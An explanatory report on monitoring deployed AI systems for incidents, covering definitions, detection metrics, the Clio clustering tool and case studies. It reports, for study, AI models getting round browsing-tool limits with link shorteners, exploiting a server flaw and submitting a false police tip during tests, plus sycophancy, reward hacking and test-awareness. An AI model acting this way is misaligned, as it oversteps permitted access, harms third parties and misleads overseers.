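# Early warning systems for AI incidents in deployment

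## What is an early warning system for AI incidents, and what must it catch?

An early warning system for AI incidents is a combination of software and people that checks an AI product while the public is using it and alerts someone able to act when the product starts to fail or be misused. An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm, such as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug and the patient takes it. If a pharmacist spots the error first, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not.

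Weather services, hospitals and drug regulators built their warning systems over decades, while AI companies and their customers are at a much earlier stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It found broad agreement that someone has to monitor AI systems after release, but little agreement on how to do it or even what to call the parts of the job.

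### From signal to action

The chain begins with a signal, an unverified observation that may indicate an incident, such as a jump in error rates, an angry email, or a screenshot on a forum. Detection occurs when software or a person notices the signal. If it crosses some threshold, the system sends an alert. Triage sorts alerts by credibility and severity so that staff can discard false alarms (alerts with no real incident behind them) and examine the worst of the rest first. Escalation passes an alert to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. Then somebody acts, for example by rolling back an update or closing an account. This last step is easy to neglect. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

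Providers, the companies that run the models, do most of the detection because they hold the usage telemetry, such as automatically recorded conversation logs and error rates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a layered arrangement. Fast classifiers, programs that score text for signs of harm, screen messages as the model answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Providers then periodically review stored logs for failures that real-time screening missed. The paper also surveys the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems, and seven describe monitoring of users. Only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, describe a way to trace problems or outputs once the model is used in someone else's product. Developers may have practices that their published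 frameworks don't describe.

Businesses that build models into their own products, known as deployers, are better placed than the model's provider to judge how much harm a wrong answer does. Yet *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures that put the share of organisations actively monitoring their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse at less than half, and at only 9% among small firms. The provider often cannot tell what a deployer does with the model's output, so both may miss a warning sign.

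Researchers and public databases mostly get involved after an event has become public. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of individual events. Researchers at MIT use a language model to triage those reports by classifying them and scoring their severity. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the daily news.

Governments mainly receive incident reports that others escalate to them. As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Most knowledge of how AI systems behave after release therefore stays with private companies (Stanford HAI, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, 2025).

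### Two definitions and what they leave out

What a warning system looks for depends on what its builders count as an incident, and the two best-known definitions disagree. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and it must have actually happened. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard", a category that includes near misses.

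*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Suppose a fraudster clones a voice, and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money. The database would record an incident, whereas the OECD would record a hazard. A warning system that alerted only on OECD incidents would not send an alert until the money was gone. The OECD's own monitor avoids this by also tracking hazards (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

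The database's wider definition also has gaps, and they may matter more for early warning. Its editors count a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot qualifies, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not. By the same logic, the database would not record a filter blocking a request for bomb-making instructions, though a run of blocked requests from one account may be the earliest sign that someone is looking for a way past the filter. The editors also normally exclude degraded performance, routine downtime, errors that stay inside testing, and statistical patterns with no identifiable event behind them. These exclusions are sensible for an archive, but a warning system that copied them would miss an AI system's slow decline.

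The OECD's definition is in one respect too broad for any early warning system in deployment, because it includes harm from development. Training a model on copyrighted material, for example, can cause harm before the product has any users.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. For a warning system, the definition matters less than what the system collects. It can use "incident" only for actual harm, as the OECD does, and still collect near misses and blocked attempts as signals. Other high-risk industries formally include near misses in detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

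### Five targets

How an incident unfolds over time largely determines where its first sign appears. The pairings below, which match each pattern to a source, are based mostly on who holds which data; nobody has compared the sources to see which detects incidents first.

A **sudden malfunction** has a clear starting point, such as when a robotaxi stops in the road and blocks an ambulance. The operator's telemetry should show it within minutes if it measures the thing that broke, but often it doesn't. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

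**Gradual loss of quality** has no noticeable starting point. A shop's support chatbot, for example, might give slightly worse answers each month as the shop's products change from the ones it was built to discuss, though no single conversation looks alarming. The trend is most likely to appear first in the deployer's own records, such as those of repeat questions or requests for a human agent, if the deployer compares each month with the last.

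In cases of **dangerous misuse by one person**, someone who asks a chatbot to help plan an attack with explosives has good reason not to report it, and there may be no victim to report it until the attack happens. The provider's conversation logs are usually the only early source of evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this kind of user monitoring as a way to find both malicious users and vulnerable ones whom the system may be harming psychologically.

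**Coordinated misuse across accounts** can get past a check that examines one conversation at a time. For example, two hundred accounts might each write a few harmless-looking product reviews for the same fraud. The evidence is what the accounts share, such as payment details, timing or near-identical prompts. An analyst can spot this early in the provider's telemetry, but only by comparing accounts. Otherwise, the operators of the website where the reviews are posted may notice first.

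The hardest thing to catch is **harm spread thinly over many users**, such as when a chatbot fails to discourage self-harm in a tiny fraction of its conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used this as a test case, searching the AI Incident Database for 2025 with a language model. They found twelve matching entries, and the model estimated that these described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six entries concerned individual people. Three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of people harmed can thus be thousands of times the number of entries.

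Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, which leaves detection to reports from the people affected. That seems right for harm that happens outside the conversation, but too pessimistic for harm visible in its text. A provider that knows what to look for can measure how often such harm appears across millions of chats. Reports from users, families or doctors are likely to be the first sign of a harm that nobody has yet identified.

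### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing models before release cannot make an early warning system redundant, though better tests would leave less for it to catch. The clearest reason is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query has a probability *p* of producing some bad behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of 1,000 queries therefore has about a 0.1% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million behaviour, which would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

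Jones and colleagues found a partial way round this. They estimated how likely each test query was to draw out the bad behaviour, even when it usually failed, and then used the ten riskiest queries to forecast the risk across a much larger number. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method worked across up to three orders of magnitude, which would mean forecasting from a thousand test queries to a million. It assumes that users will ask the same kinds of things as the testers did.

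Tests run before deployment may not show how a model will behave in real use. Test conditions differ from real ones, and some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in a medical setting, covering more than 300,000 interactions, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

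The best current answer to these problems comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those OpenAI measured after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

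However, the study greatly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", which is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way training scores it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. New behaviours rarer than about 3 in 100,000 were below the study's detection threshold, so at ten million conversations a day, about 300 cases could occur daily without being detected. The study also excluded business customers and traffic from other companies' software.

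Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of that variation. Tests that end on release day cannot measure it, so they are not enough on their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so someone has to collect reports of the harms that occur.

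### Measuring detection

Suppose a system checks 1,000 conversations, and a careful investigation later establishes that 20 of them involved a real incident. The numbers are invented.

| | System raised an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of cases examined that are real incidents, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. **Sensitivity** is the share of real incidents that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real incidents, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

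People often confuse the last two. In this table, three in four alerts are false, not one in twenty as the 5% false-positive rate might suggest, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. The share of alerts that are false rises as incidents become rarer.

In practice, the company does not have the second column. It cannot tell the four missed incidents from the 931 harmless conversations without investigating them, so checking its alerts reveals its precision but not its sensitivity. The choice of case also matters. Each conversation in a coordinated fraud might look harmless, and the system would catch the fraud only by treating a group of accounts as one case.

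To compare one month with another, a company also needs to know the **exposure**, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 while conversations rise from one million to four million, the rate per conversation has halved. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts combine how often harm occurs per use, how much use there is, and how readily people report it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats incident counts as a noisy signal for the same reason.

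The remaining two terms describe delays. **Detection delay** runs from the start of an incident to the first alert that someone acts on. If a faulty update goes out on Monday, an alert fires on Tuesday and nobody acts on it until Friday, the delay is four days. **Reporting delay** runs from the event to its appearance in a report or database. If a newspaper covers the faulty update three weeks later and a database adds it the following month, anyone who checks the database before then will see fewer recent incidents than actually occurred.

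## What can usage logs reveal, and what do they miss?

Usage logs are the most detailed evidence a provider has about its product in use. They record what the user typed and what the model replied. If the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks by itself, they can also record the commands it ran and the websites it visited. This evidence exists even if no user notices or reports a problem. But a large provider's users send millions of messages a day, so the main difficulty is deciding which ones a program or a person should examine, and how soon.

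### Screening in layers

Sidhu and colleagues describe an arrangement that divides the work among fast classifiers, slower ones and periodic review of stored logs, according to how much computing each needs. A fast classifier runs while the user waits for an answer, so it must use little computing, but it can stop a harmful reply before the user sees it. A slower classifier handles far fewer exchanges, so the provider can use more computing on each.

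The slower classifier checks only what the fast one flags, so it can't catch incidents the fast one misses. In a hypothetical system where the fast classifier flags 90% of real incidents and the slower one correctly identifies 90% of those, the pair catches 81%, and improving the slower one can't raise the total above 90%. Periodic review of stored logs is partly meant to find the incidents that the pair misses.

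Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company made of its own records that year. A first-stage scan checked about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for simple signs of internet access such as web addresses. The scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2% but still far more than any human team could have read, and passed these to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a closer reading.

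Both kinds of classifier look for harms that somebody has already described. A provider can describe a request for bomb-making instructions before anyone makes one, but it can't describe a harm it hasn't thought of. To find unanticipated harms, it needs a method that sorts conversations without relying on a list of harms.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented method of this kind, a tool that Anthropic built to summarise how people use Claude without employees having to read their conversations.

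Clio first has a model read each conversation in a sample and record a few attributes, called facets, such as the user's task or the language used. Ordinary code can compute the simplest facets, such as the number of turns. If a shop owner asks for fifty search keywords about garden sheds, the task facet might be "generate search keywords about garden sheds", with the shop's name left out.

Next, Clio groups similar conversations. A second model converts each task description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the conversations into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It assigns each conversation to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. The aim is to minimise Σ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖², where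 xᵢ is the position of conversation *i* and μᵢ is the centre of its group. Because k-means puts every conversation in a group, a rare and strange one may end up in a large group that it only loosely resembles.

Claude then reads a sample from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and short summary for it. A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. An analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and work down to formulaic articles meant to rank well in search engines. They can also colour the clusters by size, by growth or by how often the safety classifiers flagged their members. A fast-growing cluster is a natural place to look for trouble, but deciding whether its growth is unusual is a separate statistical problem.

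In research on how people use Claude, Clio filters out private information at several stages. The model is instructed to omit private details when it summarises a conversation and when it describes a cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the resulting clusters.

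Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated in several languages, each belonging to a known category. Clio put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The developers put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that rate, ten million conversations would cost about $4,900, so cost is unlikely to stop a large provider from running Clio every day.

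The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts artificial chats into broad topics. It doesn't measure how well Clio detects real incidents among millions of harmless conversations, which is what early warning requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out that the 2024 tests covered only the topic of a conversation, so nobody should cite them in support of clusters about how the model behaved or how the user felt. Many of the incidents that matter most, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, concern the model's behavior or the user's feelings.

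### What Anthropic found with it

Tamkin and colleagues report three uses of Clio for safety, of which the most convincing is detecting coordinated misuse. Clio grouped a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated network producing spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts had used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

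Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected activity at times when it seemed more likely. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer's desktop, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before the American elections that November, it ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Some clusters led to further runs and manual review, and sometimes to the removal of accounts. However, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing promotional material, which its rules already prohibited. The published cases are therefore better evidence that Clio finds familiar kinds of misuse that other checks missed than that it finds new kinds.

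The third use was to check the safety classifiers. A version of Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The disagreements were more useful because they pointed to specific errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

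That comparison treats Claude's judgments as correct, so it would miss any mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused. Still, a provider that runs this check regularly has some idea where its screening is weak.

People made the decisions, using signals from Clio. A few authorised employees read the suspicious conversations, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster. That seems right, because the clusters are rough.

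### Privacy hides small groups

Discarding small clusters protects people. If only three users discussed a particular lawsuit, a description of their conversations might be enough to identify them. But the same rule hides any harm confined to a few accounts. Suppose the minimum were fifty accounts and twelve accounts were running a fraud. Clio would drop the cluster, and an analyst looking at the results would have no way of knowing that it had existed. (The fifty is invented.)

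When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Its investigators could therefore find the twelve fraudsters. Users have to trust Anthropic to limit who sees these results and how staff use them, and outsiders see only the results that pass the filters.

Even without the minimum sizes, Clio finds only patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", so the classifiers have to detect cases such as one person asking for help with an attack.

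Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let outside researchers use it for the first time in a pilot. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each group. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before releasing it and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, depending on the group. The only information about misuse they withheld was descriptions of how users had bypassed the safeguards. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

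This is a gain in openness, but it is much too slow to warn anyone. The partnerships began in February, the conversations dated from April and May, the researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic published in August. Outside researchers may also see less small-scale harm in future, because Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Anthropic had given a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Larger minimums are reasonable for data that anyone can download, but they make the provider's own unfiltered searches more important.

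Anthropic's guidance for its partners also gives reasons not to treat clusters as a count of incidents. The tool instructs Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly and to slightly prefer clusters that do so, which favours sensitivity at the expense of precision. Claude can title a cluster of ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a cluster may grow from one month to the next only because its boundaries moved.

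Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a harm is, and using open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains. A provider would then notice something new through clustering, define it, and count it with a classifier from then on.

Counting harms in usage logs can pick up even quite rare ones. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a single week in December 2025, looking for ways Claude might undermine people's judgement. About 1 in 1,300, or over 1,100 conversations, showed a severe potential for what it calls reality distortion, meaning roughly that the user could come away with false beliefs about the world. One week's figure gives no warning by itself, but repeating the count each week with the same definition would show whether the problem was getting worse.

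### What threat reports say about detection

AI companies publish some of the misuse they find in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included hacking, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, fraud and weapons development. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits.

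The leads in such a report come from several places, not only the company's logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information as sources. Logs can be essential to an investigation that something else prompted. For example, a tip from another company might give investigators a name or a technique to search for, and the logs can then show what the person did and which other accounts were involved.

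Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had identified them through a combination of automated safeguards and human investigations, so the total doesn't show how many the safeguards would have caught alone.

For early warning, the important dates are when an operation began and when the company first acted on a sign of it. The nine-month window in the September report instead covers when Anthropic disrupted the activity, so an operation stopped in March might have started the week before or the previous summer. Because the window is nine months long, other companies that relied on the published report could have waited that long to read about a case from December. Some presumably heard sooner, since Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

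Threat reports also describe only the misuse that a company found, and Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new. They prove that providers can detect some skilled and well-funded operations, but not what share of such operations goes undetected. It would help if providers stated what first alerted them to each case and how long the accounts had been active by then. Investigators must often know both, and could probably publish them in many cases without helping future attackers.

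### Logs that nobody had checked

Some of the best evidence about delay comes from Anthropic's internal work rather than from its customers. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

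Anthropic found these three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. This first search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company searched the larger set of 481 million transcripts only after this, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

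Less serious cases took longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

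Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police did not learn of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the same date.

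When the police checked, they found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Both organisations had therefore had a record of the event since July. If the tip had not been marked as spam, detectives might have spent time on an invented lead in a murder case, and the family might have heard about it.

The order in which Anthropic searched probably explains some of the delay. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of the October cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already disclosed, and turned to milder ones only after finding no more. This was a sensible way to work through a backlog,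 but a check running alongside the tests could have flagged the police form on the day Claude submitted it.

All of these events happened in evaluations and internal use, so they should not be used to estimate how often customers' agents do similar things. The cybersecurity tests ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. As Rijo points out, the October report also doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so no rate can be calculated from it. The distinction between recording an event and detecting it does apply to deployment. Anthropic had the transcripts, the right to read them and a capable model to read them with, and it still took months to detect the events. A provider with far more customer traffic, and stricter limits on what its staff may look at, should not assume that it would do better.

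Anthropic has since started checking for some problems before they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. Anthropic says that the new tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show whether the tools would catch behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

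### Use that leaves no usable log

A provider can examine only the use that passes through its systems and whose records it is allowed to keep. The largest gap is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware. The developer receives no logs of that use. If somebody uses such a model for fraud, the first evidence has to come from the victims, a company that rents out the computers, or the websites where the fraud takes place.

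Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their data. Clio excludes these customers even when Anthropic runs it for safety, and the safety runs cover only part of the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software. A fast classifier could in principle still check unretained traffic as it passes. But if a new kind of harm comes to light in June, the provider can't go back to check whether it was already happening in March. Customers often have good reasons for these agreements. A hospital, for example, may not want another company to hold its patients' records. Since no one else can review its past usage, the hospital should keep and examine its own logs.

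A provider may also not screen all the traffic it handles. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case. A low number of alerts may just mean that a filter was off, so a provider needs to know which traffic its classifiers examined before relying on that number.

The remaining gap would exist even if a provider kept every word, because a log ends when the conversation does. It may show that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a drug, but it won't show whether the patient took it. It may include a question about how a lock works, but not whether the person asking is a locksmith or a burglar. Tamkin and colleagues count both problems among Clio's fundamental limits, which a better model would not remove. Where a business has built the model into its own product, the consequences may appear only in that business's records of refunds,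 complaints or accidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation sees all the signs of harm. When an answer looks fine but causes problems once someone acts on it, the person affected is usually the first to notice.

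## When do users notice a failure before the company does?

Microsoft's internal records give some idea of how often people find a fault that monitoring software has missed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in the company's generative AI services, but only 13.7% in its other cloud services. Monitors were also less reliable in the AI services, where 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

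The 38.3% includes reports from both customers and Microsoft's own engineers. Chen and colleagues don't separate the two, so the share that customers found is presumably lower.

Part of the explanation is that the AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service. One monitor in the paper raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls to other software fail within an hour. A nonsensical answer from a model doesn't count as a failure in this sense, because the request still went through. Invalid output, including mistakes by content filters, was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied closely, and was often found only when a user reported it. The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents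 that monitors reported, compared with about 74 in other services.

Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the monitors' sensitivity. Lowering the 4% threshold, or measuring over less than an hour, would catch some problems sooner but also raise more false alarms. Only 6.6% of the reports from people were false, so in the AI services people were more reliable than the monitors. But their reports were harder to act on. Engineers took longer to resolve them and had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' alerts. A monitor's alert identifies the service at fault and often links to instructions for fixing it, while a customer may know only that something is wrong.

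All of this comes from one company, which withheld the absolute numbers, and from a period when its AI monitoring was immature. A provider with better monitors might rely on people much less. But the records leave out any bad answers that nobody noticed or reported. The published figures also don't show how long customers knew about a fault before the engineers did, and individual cases give a better idea of that.

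### Three days of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew at each stage.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that this one felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have shown what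 was bothering them. The company decided to launch based on the evaluations and the A/B test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

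OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault, which is short for one that produces no error messages but long enough to matter when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI doesn't say how much users' complaints contributed to the detection compared with its other signals. Its own testers noticed the problem first and reported it before the update went out, but OpenAI gave their reports too little weight against favourable ratings. It has since said that it will block a launch on the basis of such judgements even when the A/B test looks good.

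OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle and so didn't actively announce it. Users who found ChatGPT strangely enthusiastic that weekend had no obvious reason to connect this with a new version.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic took much longer to sort out a decline in the quality of Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three separate changes in March and April 2026.

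| Change | Introduced | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | Claude seemed less intelligent | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive | 10 April | 15 |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | Code quality fell | 20 April | 4 |

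Anthropic made the first change on purpose. It lowered the effort setting because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits, but users told the company that they would rather wait. A monitor could have measured both the delay and the loss of quality, but not which one customers minded more.

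The second was a bug that affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

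Anthropic had tested the instruction to keep answers short internally for several weeks and found no problems. It later ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The complaints also differed from one another, because the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). One programmer might have found Claude careless in mid-March, while another had no trouble until resuming a session after lunch in April.

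Complaints were also a poor guide to whether a fix had worked. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published on 14 April, describes heavy users who were still angry about Claude's performance. According to Anthropic's dates, the first two problems had ended by then and the third hadn't started. The complaints may have lagged behind the faults, or they may have had another cause that Anthropic didn't find.

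Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Nolan describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had begun reading fewer files before editing code, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably wrong about some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of Claude's reasoning without reducing it. Others suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company denied. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but gave different reasons. A company that dismisses a complaint because the proposed cause is wrong may therefore miss a real fault.

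Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the program, or posted specific, reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets. This seems a particularly good idea, since employees can't notice a fault that their own version doesn't have.

### When engineers can't see the conversation

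Anthropic faced a different obstacle in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to InfoQ (2025), the problem initially looked like normal variation in performance. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, dates the first bug to 5 August, but the company did not open an incident until about four weeks later. The bug affected only a small percentage of requests to one model, and its impact grew from 29 August, which may be why it took so long to stand out.

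Willison's blog post about the episode, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why it struggled to investigate. Its evaluations didn't capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's records could therefore contain evidence that the engineers who needed it were unable to read.

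Users who send feedback can thus alert the company to a problem and give engineers a conversation they are allowed to examine. A public post saying that Claude has got worse can also alert the company, but it gives engineers no conversation to examine unless the user includes it. Providers could get more of these conversations by asking people who complain whether an engineer may look at the exchange. This would preserve everyone else's privacy.

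### Ratings that reward the wrong behaviour

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers produce far more feedback than written complaints could, and the ratings are easy to count. But they measure whether a user liked an answer, not whether it helped them.

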